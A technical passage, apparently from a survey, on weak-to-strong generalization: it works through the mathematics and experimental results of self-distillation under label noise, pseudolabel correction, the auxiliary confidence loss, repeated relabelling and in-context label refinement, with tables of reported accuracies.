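The misfit is the average difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The last term, ε, is zero when the student reproduces an average over all the supervisors that random variation in training might have produced and that would have led to the same student. Suppose the right answer is 1, and training is equally likely to give a supervisor that answers 0.6 or one that answers 0.8. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.10. A student that answers 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, so it gains 0.01, which equals the misfit when that is also measured as a squared difference. But if every possible supervisor would answer 0.2, a student that reproduces their average also answers 0.2, and both the misfit and the gain are zero.

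The distinction also affects how much weight a frozen prompted prediction should get. Suppose 60% of the answers in a group of similar questions are "true", so the right target for the group is 0.6. The weak labels scatter around 0.6 with variance v, while the prompted prediction is always off by the same amount, b. The expected squared error of the arithmetic blend is

(1 − α)²v + α²b²

which is smallest when α = v / (v + b²). With v = 0.09 and b = 0.2, the best share for the student is 0.69. But training doesn't fit one target at a time. If the student effectively averages 25 labels, the variance falls to 0.0036 and the best share drops to 0.08. Fitting has already removed most of the supervisor's noise, whereas the prompt's error is the same on all 25 examples.

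If the supervisor also has a constant error, a, averaging removes neither a nor the model's constant error, b, and the target is off by (1 − α)a + αb. With a = 0.3 and b = −0.1, setting α to 0.75 cancels the errors, but finding that value requires knowing both of them. If a and b have the same sign, no α between 0 and 1 gives a smaller constant error than using the less biased source alone.

### Self-distillation under label noise

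The trade-off that Das and Sanghavi found between variance and bias follows from the mathematics of self-distillation. In their linear regression, the label noise has mean zero and is independent across examples. The first copy of the model fits the labels with a penalty on large coefficients.

The penalty shrinks what the first copy learns. Consider one direction in the data, meaning a combination of features along which the examples vary. Along it, the first copy recovers only a fraction k of whatever pattern the labels contain. This fraction is close to 1 if the examples vary a lot in that direction and close to 0 if they vary little. If the second copy gives a share α to the first copy's predictions, it recovers a fraction

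k[1 − α(1 − k)]

With k = 0.5, the fraction falls from 0.5 at α = 0 to 0.25 at α = 1, which cuts the variance due to noise to a quarter. But the second copy misses 75% of the true signal, compared with 50% for the first, so the squared bias more than doubles.

The best share balances the two. With only this one direction, it works out as

best α = 2(N − S) / (N + S)

where S is the squared size of the true coefficient and N is the noise variance divided by the strength of the penalty. The best share is 0 when N equals S, reaches 1 when N is three times S, and goes above 1 when there is still more noise. "Anti-learning" is therefore less strange than it sounds. In this setting, a share above 1 is a way of shrinking a noisy direction even further.

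Raising the penalty also increases shrinkage. Das and Sanghavi prove that self-distillation can beat even the best penalty if the true signal is strongest in the directions where the examples vary most and there is enough noise. They also show that in some cases self-distillation brings no improvement.

The same formula shows why systematic errors survive. If the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern along a direction with k = 0.9, the second copy at α = 1 retains 81% of that pattern. It also retains 81% of the true signal in that direction, so the ratio of error to signal stays the same.

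Das and Sanghavi prove a sharper result for true-or-false labels when a random fraction of them is flipped and the second copy trains only on the first copy's probabilities. For one setting of the penalty, their theorem covers flip rates between 37.5% and 46.1%. In that range, the first copy is only as accurate as its labels, while the second gets every answer right. The first copy still predicts the wrong labels it was given, but with less confidence than the correct ones, and a second round of fitting moves those wrong predictions past 0.5 to the correct answer. With few enough flips, the first copy is already perfect, and with too many, the second doesn't help. The proof assumes unlimited data, no overlap in features between the two classes, and equal similarity between all examples within a class.

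*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) drops the assumption that the classes are cleanly separated. It analyzes a linear classifier trained on two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points with randomly flipped labels. It uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives precise results but not a rigorous proof. Most of the benefit of self-distillation came from removing label noise, and hardened predictions did this nearly as well as soft ones. When all the labels were correct, soft predictions improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

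The benefit was largest for medium-sized datasets. With very little data, the first copy's predictions are too poor to correct anything, and with a lot of data there is little left to correct. In a check on photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped, one round improved accuracy by about 5 points at medium sizes. Repeating the process can make the classifier worse. If the penalty is very strong and there are too few examples for the amount of scatter in the clouds, endless rounds reduce the classifier to guessing. If one class is more common than the other, repeated rounds can also push the classifier towards giving nearly every example the same answer, though fixing its offset early largely prevented this.

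None of this applies directly to a prompted prediction. The student answers without having seen the weak labels, so its errors, like the constant b above, do not come from those labels.

### Pseudolabel correction

In another line of theory, the student can correct the supervisor's errors if similar questions have correct labels. A pseudolabel is a model's prediction used as a training label, and pseudolabel correction means that the student becomes more accurate than the pseudolabels it trained on. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens under certain conditions in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*.

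The analysis starts with a definition of which examples are neighbours. Neighbouring images might be pictures that become nearly identical after small changes such as cropping, and neighbouring texts might be paraphrases. The main condition, called expansion, holds with factor c if, within each class, every small group of examples has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the group (or covering the whole class). The classes must also be well separated, so that neighbours rarely have different true answers, and training must favour a student that gives neighbours the same answer.

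An example shows how this corrects mistakes. Suppose the supervisor has mislabelled 200 of 1,000 questions whose true answer is "true", the student copies 100 of those mistakes, and c = 5.

1. Those 100 questions have a neighbourhood of at least 500.
2. At most 200 of the 500 have wrong labels, so at least 300 have correct ones.
3. A student that treats neighbours alike must also answer "false" on those 300, contradicting their labels.

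If the student copies the 100 mistakes, it matches 100 more labels but contradicts at least 300 others, so it fits the labels better overall by answering those 100 questions correctly.

The theorem requires that the pseudolabels be wrong on less than a third of each class and that c be greater than 3. It then gives

student's error ≤ 2e / (c − 1) + 2cμ / (c − 1)

where e is the error rate of the pseudolabels and μ is the fraction of examples that small changes can carry across the boundary between classes. In this bound, c can be no larger than 1 divided by the error rate in the worst class. If μ is zero and the errors are evenly spread, labels that are 70% right guarantee at best an error of 26%, which is a small improvement on 30%. Labels that are 80% right can guarantee an error as low as 10%.

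This gives the blend in the worked example a second way to beat both sources. Even if the blended labels only match the student's 80% accuracy, training on them could raise accuracy further, as long as the remaining mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours.

Lang and colleagues relaxed several of these conditions. Their student only has to treat most examples like most of their neighbours. They also require expansion only for groups of examples that the student's own errors and correct answers could form. The version they use here measures how well correctly labelled examples connect to mislabelled ones. If a large enough group makes up half of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than c times half of the mislabelled ones. For a student that is fully consistent across neighbours, the bound becomes

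student's error ≤ d + e(1 − 1.5c)

where d is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels. If it disagrees exactly as often as the supervisor is wrong, so that d = e, the bound guarantees an improvement only when c is above two thirds.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text model. Among negative reviews, the measured expansion was 0.85, and the error fell from 11% for the rule to 4% for the student. Among positive reviews, expansion was 0.50, and the error rose from 33% to 35%. The bound had predicted an improvement only for the negative reviews. The test used a single dataset, and the researchers estimated expansion with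 a heuristic that may miss the worst case.

Whether a label can be corrected depends as much on the student as on the data. A classifier that only counts words could fit the rule perfectly by looking for "incredible" and "horrible", and would then copy all the rule's mistakes. A pretrained model also represents the rest of the review. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this idea and traces the needed connections to "overlap" examples, which contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can learn.

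A prompted language model probably doesn't meet these conditions. The theorems describe a student after training, and a prompt does nothing to make answers consistent across paraphrases. Ordinary fine-tuning on a blended target doesn't explicitly enforce consistency either, although a good pretrained representation may provide some of it.

Errors within a class can also easily exceed the one-third limit in the theorem by Wei and colleagues. A student that leans towards "true" might be right on 98% of true claims and 62% of false ones. Its accuracy on a balanced set is 80%, but it is wrong on 38% of the false claims. If the supervisor and the prompted student are both wrong about a whole type of question, those questions may have no correctly labelled neighbours.

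## Letting the student's current predictions overrule the supervisor

Burns and colleagues replaced the frozen prompted prediction with the student's current prediction. At each training step, they rounded this prediction to yes or no and mixed it with the weak label. They called this an auxiliary confidence loss, and it was their most successful method on the language tasks.

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels limits how far a student can outperform its supervisor. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that the student's gain can't exceed a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models, measured as a KL divergence. Training on weak labels minimizes this disagreement, so a student needs a target that lets it disagree with the supervisor if it is to stay ahead. In their experiments,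 GPT-2 students learned to judge which chatbot reply was less harmful, and with more epochs of training their accuracy fell towards the supervisor's. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, dropped below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, GPT-2-Base.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

As before, q is the student's current probability for "true", and L(t, q) is the cross-entropy when the target is t. Let h be the hardened prediction, which is 1 if q is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

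(1 − α) L(w, q) + α L(h, q) = L((1 − α)w + αh, q)

The right-hand side is the arithmetic blend with h in place of the frozen p.

This is also the formula for hard bootstrapping, but Burns and colleagues gave the student's predictions much more weight than Reed and colleagues had, with α reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They raised α linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, so the student learned something about the task before its own answers counted for much. They also moved the threshold to the median prediction in each batch, so h was 1 for exactly half of the examples.

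### Why rounding matters

Suppose training could change the prediction on one example without affecting any other. Suppose also that the threshold is 0.5, the weak label is w = 0.9, and the student's share is α = 0.75.

With a soft prediction treated as a constant, the student would still end up at 0.9, only at a quarter of the usual speed.

If the gradient also passes through the target, as in Reed and colleagues' soft version, the slope includes an entropy term. With z for the log-odds of q, it is

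(1 − α)(q − w) − αzq(1 − q)

The last term pushes the prediction further from 0.5 in the direction it already leans. The push is zero at 0.5 and fades near 0 and 1. With these numbers, it is slightly too weak to keep the student on the "false" side. Wherever the student starts, it ends at about 0.994, agreeing with the supervisor but with more certainty. The student could keep a "false" answer only if α were above about 0.76.

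With a hardened prediction, the slope is

q − (1 − α)w − αh

Here it makes no difference whether the gradient passes through the target, because h is flat everywhere except at the threshold. The student moves towards (1 − α)w while its prediction is below 0.5, and towards (1 − α)w + α while it is above. If the lower value is itself below 0.5, there are two places where the prediction can settle. For w = 0.9, they are:

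| Student's share α | Student starts below 0.5 | Student starts above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.975 |

At α = 0.25, a student whose prediction starts at 0.2 gets a target of 0.675. Training toward this target moves the prediction past 0.5, where h becomes 1 and the target rises to 0.925, so the student ends up agreeing with the weak label. At the larger values of α, the student's prediction stays on the side of 0.5 where it started.

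In general, an answer of "false" can hold out against a weak label above 0.5 if

α > 1 − 0.5 / w

This is the same condition under which a frozen blend overturns the label when p = 0, because hardening treats the student as completely certain. A prediction of 0.45 counts the same as one of 0.01. If p were frozen at 0.45, the blend would be 0.56 at α = 0.75 and the weak label would stand, whereas hardening lets the student overrule it by ignoring how unsure the student is.

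### Lock-in

Since α starts at 0, the weak label is the whole target at first. For w = 0.9, the student's prediction can settle on "false" only after α passes 0.44, which happens about 12% of the way through training if α is rising to 0.75. The prediction settles on whichever side of 0.5 it is on at that point, because later steps only move it further from 0.5.

A student on the "false" side settles at 0.225 whether or not it is right. It has corrected its supervisor if the true answer is "false", but has discarded a correct label if the true answer is "true". If both models wrongly favour "true", the student's prediction rises to 0.975, so the loss makes the student more confident in the shared mistake than the supervisor was.

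This helps overall if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. In the earlier example with independent errors, the student was right in 63% of disagreements, so protecting its answers would do more good than harm. Protecting them would hurt overall if the student were less accurate than its supervisor.

### What shared parameters change

Real examples don't train in isolation. Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs on the language tasks, so each example changed the student directly only twice, and most of the movement in its prediction came from training on other examples. For small steps, the change in the log-odds of example i is roughly

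Δzᵢ = −η Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ (qⱼ − tⱼ)

where η is the step size and tⱼ is the target for example j. Kᵢⱼ measures how much the two predictions depend on the same parameters. It is large for similar questions and near zero for unrelated ones.

Suppose ten questions are so similar that the student always gives them the same probability, and the true answer to each is "false". The supervisor gives 0.1 on seven and 0.9 on the other three, so the average weak label is 0.34. The student starts at 0.6, slightly favouring the wrong answer. In isolation, the three mislabelled questions would end at 0.975. Because the parameters are shared, the seven correct labels pull all ten predictions down. Once they fall below 0.5, h is 0 for all ten, and at α = 0.75 the predictions settle at 0.085, so the student overrules all three wrong labels.

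But the predictions have to fall below 0.5 before the "true" side becomes stable. With an average weak label of 0.34, that happens once α exceeds 0.24, about 6% of the way through training. If the group's predictions are still above 0.5 then, they settle at 0.835, and the student keeps its original mistake even though seven of the ten labels were right.

The same deadline applies in the reverse case, where the supervisor is wrong on seven of the ten questions and the average label is 0.66. A student that correctly starts at 0.2 keeps its answer only if training on the labels hasn't pushed its prediction above 0.5 before α reaches 0.24. A slow warm-up therefore favours the answer implied by most of the labels on similar questions, while a fast one favours the student's initial prediction. The best speed depends on whether the supervisor's errors are scattered or systematic, which nobody knows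 without true labels. Xu and colleagues report that the warm-up needs careful tuning.

Burns and colleagues tested a case where the student could learn the supervisor's errors almost at once. They added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked what the student thought. To match its training labels, the student only had to repeat the verdict. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.2 and 0.8 on the original questions. The 0.046 has an uncertainty of 0.108, so it could easily be zero, although the loss did bring clear gains on several tasks. The low average may be because a student that learns to copy during the warm-up already agrees with the supervisor's labels when α becomes large, so the loss reinforces the copied answers.

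Errors can also be easy to imitate without appearing in the prompt. In another experiment, the researchers built supervisors from a subset of the features available to the student, a simple linear classifier. Plain training then improved little on the supervisor. When they instead flipped labels at random, keeping the same overall accuracy, the student did substantially better than its labels. They also put all the errors on the longest questions in a dataset, and the student overfitted to those errors much faster than to a real weak model's.

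### The median threshold

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student that answers "true" to everything would have every answer confirmed. Using the batch median as the threshold prevents this. If four predictions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 turns them all into "true", but the median is 0.75, so the lower two become "false". The hardened prediction then depends on how an example ranks within its batch, and an example near the middle can get different labels in different batches.

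This assumes that half of the answers are true, which was approximately right for these datasets. If only one answer in five were true, at least 30% of the hardened predictions would be wrong. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the proportion of true answers from the weak labels. In their experiments, balancing had little or no effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it made a significant difference in a few. They consider it practical only when there are few possible answers, so it isn't suited to open-ended text.

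### Results in the GPT-4 family

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student did almost as well as if it had trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4, trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5.

The gain depended on the size of the gap between student and supervisor. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also helped little or did harm on some datasets, such as those where larger models did worse even with true labels. We would expect some of this from the lock-in mechanism, since a small student has fewer correct beliefs to protect. But the largest students also had a larger α, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of size. When the weak label is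 0.9 and the student predicts "false", the blended target is 0.45 at α = 0.5, barely below the threshold, but 0.225 at α = 0.75.

The researchers tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the datasets. They held out GPT-4 and most of the datasets, so the headline figure is less likely to come from fitting the method to the test.

Other measurements also suggest that the student was overruling its supervisor. Agreement between the two models fell significantly, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor, even though it had been trained on the supervisor's labels.

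The student also overfit less to the weak labels. For large gaps, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added only about 5 percentage points to PGR, compared with 15 for plain fine-tuning. The gain was smaller because the student's accuracy fell less late in training.

For the largest students, five-shot prompting with weak labels matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better still.

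### Other confidence losses

Burns and colleagues also tried simpler ways to make the student confident. One loss included the term −(q − 0.5)², which falls as the student's prediction q moves away from 0.5, and another penalized entropy. Both helped in early experiments that trained only a new final layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, both generally did worse than the main confidence loss. They also did poorly when one class was much more common than the other.

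The product confidence loss multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the result as a target without passing a gradient through it. This is the product blend with the current prediction in place of the frozen one:

log-odds(t) = log-odds(w) + log-odds(q)

If w is above 0.5, the target is always higher than q, so training on an isolated example keeps pushing the student toward the supervisor's answer until the student is certain of it. If the student starts out confident in its own answer, this only takes longer. With w = 0.9 and q = 0.02, the target is 0.16, so the upward push is 0.14, compared with 0.88 in plain training. This slowdown may be enough to help in a short run, since other examples can reinforce the student's answer in the meantime.

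In preliminary tests, the product loss consistently beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks, but it did poorly compared with the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no improvement. This is consistent with the math, because the mean halves the sum of the log-odds, so the prediction on an isolated example settles at w, as in plain training. Since each target in the product loss depends on only one example, the loss might suit tasks where the median makes no sense. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses both the product loss and the main confidence loss as baselines.

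Reverse cross-entropy exchanges the roles of the label and the prediction:

−[q ln w + (1 − q) ln(1 − w)]

The slope of reverse cross-entropy is −q(1 − q) times the log-odds of w. For a weak label of w = 0.9 and a student prediction of q = 0.02, the upward push is only 0.04. As with the product loss, a confident student can disagree with the supervisor for a long time, but the disagreement is not stable. When the supervisor is unsure, with w = 0.55, ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student towards 0.55, while reverse cross-entropy pulls it slowly all the way to "true".

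### Tests on open models

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with Llama 3 8B as the student and Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor. The group used α = 0.5 and set the threshold at the median of the latest 32 predictions. It scored the models on how well they ranked true answers above false ones, and left out four datasets on which all the models were nearly perfect. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21.

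EleutherAI calls this weak evidence for a small benefit. If gains and losses were equally likely, 16 or more gains in 21 datasets would occur only about 1.3% of the time. But a one-sided t-test, which takes the size of the differences into account, gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses their ranks, gave p = 0.079. The gains were probably small in most cases, with some larger losses among the other five datasets.

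The result is consistent with the one on GPT-4. EleutherAI estimated where its models fall on the curves that Burns and colleagues published, assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size. The confidence loss also made little difference at that point on the curves in the original experiments.

EleutherAI also tried an entropy penalty and a "confidence window", which trained the student only on examples where its current prediction was not too far from 0.5, so that its confident answers were not reinforced. Neither method was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

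Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported larger gains in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and five different supervisors with roughly a billion parameters each. The confidence loss raised PGR with all five supervisors, by 0.04 to 0.17, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.63. Their formula uses the student's most likely answer and has no median threshold, so the gains did not depend on forcing the student's predictions to be balanced.

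The same loss was less useful for generating text. In slot filling, the model extracts details such as a restaurant's name from a request to a home assistant. On this task, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student, the loss lowered PGR for four of the five supervisors. The individual figures are unreliable because results varied widely between runs and the supervisors were already close to the ceiling. In generation, the hardened prediction is the student's choice of the next token. When several wordings would be acceptable, the student's confidence in a particular token may be weak evidence that the answer is right.

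Two later papers tested the loss on preferences between chatbot replies. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found slight gains with GPT-2 students at α = 0.2, and better results when it used reverse cross-entropy for the weak labels. The paper kept α low because small batches made the loss unstable. With α = 0.2, a student can keep its own prediction only when the supervisor's confidence in the opposite answer is below 0.625, so the experiment hardly tests whether the student can overrule a confident supervisor.

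Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 models and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. On a dataset about harmlessness, the confidence loss was slightly worse than cross-entropy for five of six pairs of models, by at most 0.4 percentage points. On HH-RLHF, a harder dataset of human preferences, it was better for all six. The gains there were at most 0.15 points for the GPT-2 students but larger for the Qwen students:

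| Supervisor and student | Cross-entropy | Confidence loss | Best loss tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, Qwen 7B | 68.45% | 68.80% | 69.25% |
| Qwen 1.8B, Qwen 14B | 66.03% | 67.73% | 69.20% |
| Qwen 7B, Qwen 14B | 67.90% | 69.20% | 70.85% |

The losses in the last column combine ordinary and reverse cross-entropy. They don't use the student's hardened predictions, so some of the benefit of a confident student doesn't seem to require explicitly training it on its own answers.

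The confidence loss also has trouble when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* compared several methods, including the confidence loss, with RAVEN, which learns which of several weak supervisors to rely on. The tests used students of up to 14 billion parameters on product reviews and up to 70 billion on medical exams. On text classification, RAVEN improved on the best competing method by 57%. Because it has several supervisors, RAVEN can start by training the student only on examples where they all agree, which gives the student a better basis for judging them later.

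Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss in every training run, so their students' gains can't be attributed to it specifically. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right, the weakly trained students were right 71.9% of the time. These students returned to their original answers more often on new questions than on training questions, so what they had learned from the supervisor only partly carried over.

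None of these experiments repeats the conditions behind the jump from 25% to nearly 80%. Under EleutherAI's assumptions, even a 70-billion-parameter student has about 1/800 of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The later results are consistent with a benefit that grows with the student's size, but they don't establish how large it becomes.

### Repeated relabelling

The confidence loss always keeps some weight on the weak label, at least a quarter in the settings that Burns and colleagues used. EleutherAI also tried removing the weak labels after the first round. Once the student was trained, it relabelled its training set, and EleutherAI trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the new labels. The group then repeated the procedure once.

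Two rounds brought no consistent improvement, although there was a good reason to expect one. If the first student is better than its supervisor, its labels are better too, and a second copy that reproduced them perfectly would do no worse than the first.

EleutherAI used the weak labels to fit small classifiers to the student's internal activations, then trained the student on the classifiers' predictions. In a related test, it dropped the 10% of examples where such a classifier's prediction differed most from the weak label. Both approaches performed poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. The group suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything a model of this size has learned about these tasks.

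More rounds might also lead the student away from the task. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds the student would converge on whatever function is most natural to it, even if that function is unrelated to the original question. Only the first round uses the weak labels directly, so later labels can't restore a correct distinction that the student has lost.

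## Showing the student weak labels and training on its revised answers

EleutherAI's repeated relabelling dropped the weak labels after the first round. Label refinement keeps using weak labels, but puts some of them in the strong model's prompt instead of in the loss. The model generates its own answers from this prompt and then trains on them. Because the model blends the weak labels with its own predictions when it generates these answers, there is no α to choose. The method also applies directly to open-ended text, where the confidence loss was less useful.

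### Fresh answers and corrections

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, used a method called in-context refinement. They showed the strong model a few weakly labelled examples before each new training question and had it answer the question. They then fine-tuned the strong model on these answers, without the examples in its prompt.

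One of their tasks was to teach a model to talk like a pirate. They instructed Falcon 7B, a small model, to answer as a pirate and asked it who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered John Wayne. GPT-3.5 Turbo, after seeing Falcon's answers to other questions, gave the correct answer, Paul Newman, in the same style.

The prompt did not include Falcon's answer about Billy the Kid. In this method, the weak labels show what kind of answer to give, but they aren't evidence about the question being asked. In the blends described so far, w is the supervisor's own answer to the same question. In-context refinement doesn't use that answer, so it can't benefit from it when the supervisor is right and the strong model is wrong, which was the case for 14% of questions in the earlier example with independent errors.

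In another procedure, ask-to-improve, the strong model sees one question with its weak answer and an instruction to improve it, and then trains on the corrected version. Somerstep and colleagues used this only in a test of gender representation. GPT-4o wrote a short biography of a famous woman in each of 52 male-dominated jobs, then added factual errors. For example, it made the astronomer Vera Rubin a botanist with a Nobel Prize in Literature. The researchers report that when the strong model inferred the aim from several such answers, it picked up "toxic values" from the false accounts of women's achievements. They therefore had it correct one answer at a time.

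| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy (0–10) | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nothing | 8.97 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Flawed biographies | 7.80 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Corrected biographies | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Nothing | 8.76 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Flawed biographies | 6.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Corrected biographies | 8.77 | 98% |

Correcting the biographies avoided the loss of accuracy and kept nearly all of the change in representation. The accuracy test is narrow, though, because it covered only biographies of the 52 women in the training data.

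### Refinement against a half-and-half blend

In the pirate task, GPT-4o scored each fine-tuned model from 1 to 10 for content and for style, on two sets of 100 questions. Somerstep and colleagues also wanted to compare refinement with the confidence loss, but they had no access to the weights of OpenAI's models. Instead, they trained on each question twice, once with the weak answer and once with the strong model's own answer, which amounts to a fixed blend with α = 0.5. This is a useful test of the blend but a poor substitute for the confidence loss, whose targets change during training.

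They also tried a chain, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from the weak answers and then supervised GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over four weak supervisors, GPT-4o-mini scored as follows:

| Training answers | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Half weak, half the model's own | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
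| Chain through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |

The blend kept most of the content but lost the pirate style, probably because the student's own answers, which made up half of the training set, were in ordinary prose. Refinement did better because the student had seen the intended style in its prompt. Refinement improves the student's own answer before training, whereas a fixed blend can only change how much weight that answer gets.

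Style still suffered somewhat on AlpacaEval. In a third procedure, infer-and-respond, the strong model describes the style of the weak answers in one sentence, then receives that sentence as an instruction when it answers the training questions. Somerstep and colleagues report that this improved the style scores.

They also tested in-context refinement on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Training GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on weak solutions often made it substantially worse than it was before fine-tuning, while training on refined solutions improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, even refined solutions brought only limited gains.

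Somerstep and colleagues argue that a student should have to beat both its supervisor and the same model without weak supervision. PGR can be positive even when weak supervision makes the model worse. Suppose the supervisor scores 40%, the strong model scores 75% before fine-tuning and 60% after it, and the ceiling is 80%. PGR is then 0.5, although fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 15 points.

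### Keeping answers on which both models agree

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. They prompted the student, Llama 2 70B, with four randomly chosen weak solutions and had it solve each training problem. They kept a problem only if the student's final answer matched the weak supervisor's, and fine-tuned the student on the supervisor's solutions, the student's own, or both.

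Their comparisons on GSM8K separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the check. The figures are test accuracies after one round of fine-tuning:

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | All weak solutions | Weak solutions, agreed | All in-context solutions | In-context solutions, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 25.17% | 29.04% | 42.91% | 58.61% | 59.21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.81% | 42.38% | 53.68% | 61.71% − 2.57 = 59.14% | 61.71% |
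| Mistral 7B | 59.51% | 61.33% | 65.96% | 62.32% | 65.43% |

With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, training on all the in-context solutions gave 59.14%. The check added 2.57 points to that, compared with 0.60 with Gemma and 3.11 with Mistral. It helped much more when the student trained on the supervisor's solutions, adding nearly 14 points with Gemma, because it removed many wrong solutions. Among the problems that passed, 88% to 92% of the final answers were correct. Agreement is strong evidence of a correct answer here because a problem has many possible wrong answers.

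Most of the improvement came from the prompt. Llama 2 70B scored 18.35% zero-shot, even when told to think step by step, and 56.48% with four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt. Gemma is right about a quarter of the time, so probably only about one of the four was correct. The examples seem to have shown the student how to set out a solution, which it could then do better than Gemma. After a second round of selection and fine-tuning, the best version reached 60.12%, a PGR of 0.76, compared with 0.08 for training on all of Gemma's solutions. Choosing better examples for the prompt raised accuracy to 64.06% before any fine-tuning, but it is hard to know which examples are better without true answers.

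The check worked less well on MATH. With Gemma, the two models agreed on only 448 of 6,000 problems, too few to train on, so Yang and colleagues added randomly chosen problems on which the models disagreed. Only about 32% of the resulting in-context answers were correct. Selecting by agreement also tends to discard hard problems. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tries to recover them by having the fine-tuned student answer the discarded questions and keeping the answers that pass a second test of uncertainty.

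In a further stage, Yang and colleagues used the supervisor's mistakes as examples of what to avoid. They sampled ten solutions per problem from the fine-tuned student and treated its most common answer as correct if at least six solutions agreed on it. They then trained the student to prefer a solution with that answer over one without it. One solution in each pair always came from the weak supervisor. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.03% to 64.52% with Gemma and from 62.62% to 66.19% with Llama 2 7B. When both solutions came from the student, Llama 2 7B's accuracy instead fell slightly, to 62.40%. The weak labels therefore still helped, even though the student was far more accurate than its supervisor.

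Refinement is less useful if the strong model answers badly in context. On OlympicArena, a set of very difficult problems from several subjects, the student, Llama 3 70B, scored 8.63% with weak examples in its prompt, while its supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored 11.82%. After one round, training on the student's agreed solutions gave 9.58%, while training on the supervisor's gave 12.78%. The preference stage reached 15.65%, compared with 12.46% for training on all the weak solutions, a difference of ten of the 313 test questions.

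### Flawed examples in a prompt

Refinement depends on how well a model can learn a task from examples that contain mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried five-shot prompts with weak labels, which generally did worse than training with the confidence loss. Better supervisors raised the accuracy of prompting, and small students did worse with it than with plain fine-tuning on weak labels. The prompted students answered the test questions directly, whereas refinement adds a round of fine-tuning, so these results don't show how refinement would compare with the confidence loss on the same tasks.

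Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, measured how much random label errors reduce accuracy. They showed Llama 2 7B ten labeled tweets, chosen from a pool for their similarity to a new tweet, and asked whether the new one was hate speech. Accuracy fell from 71.4% with correct labels to 64.7% when 30% of the pool's labels were wrong, and to 55.8% when half were. By contrast, *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) found transformers, the type of network behind these language models, fairly robust to such errors. It tested them on simple mathematical functions, which have fewer other sources of error.

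Kang and colleagues also trained a small model to correct all ten labels together, using true labels for a tenth of the training set. This largely protected the accuracy of the final answers, but the corrections sometimes made the labels worse. On SST-5, which asks for one of five grades of sentiment, when 10% of the original labels were wrong, the corrections lowered the share of right labels from about 90% to 67.3%.

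### The latent-concept model

Somerstep and colleagues explain refinement by treating a language model as a mixture of many ways of answering, which they call concepts. One concept might be to answer as a pirate and another to answer as an ordinary assistant. The prompt doesn't name the concept, so the model infers it from the examples, in effect by Bayes' rule, and then answers accordingly:

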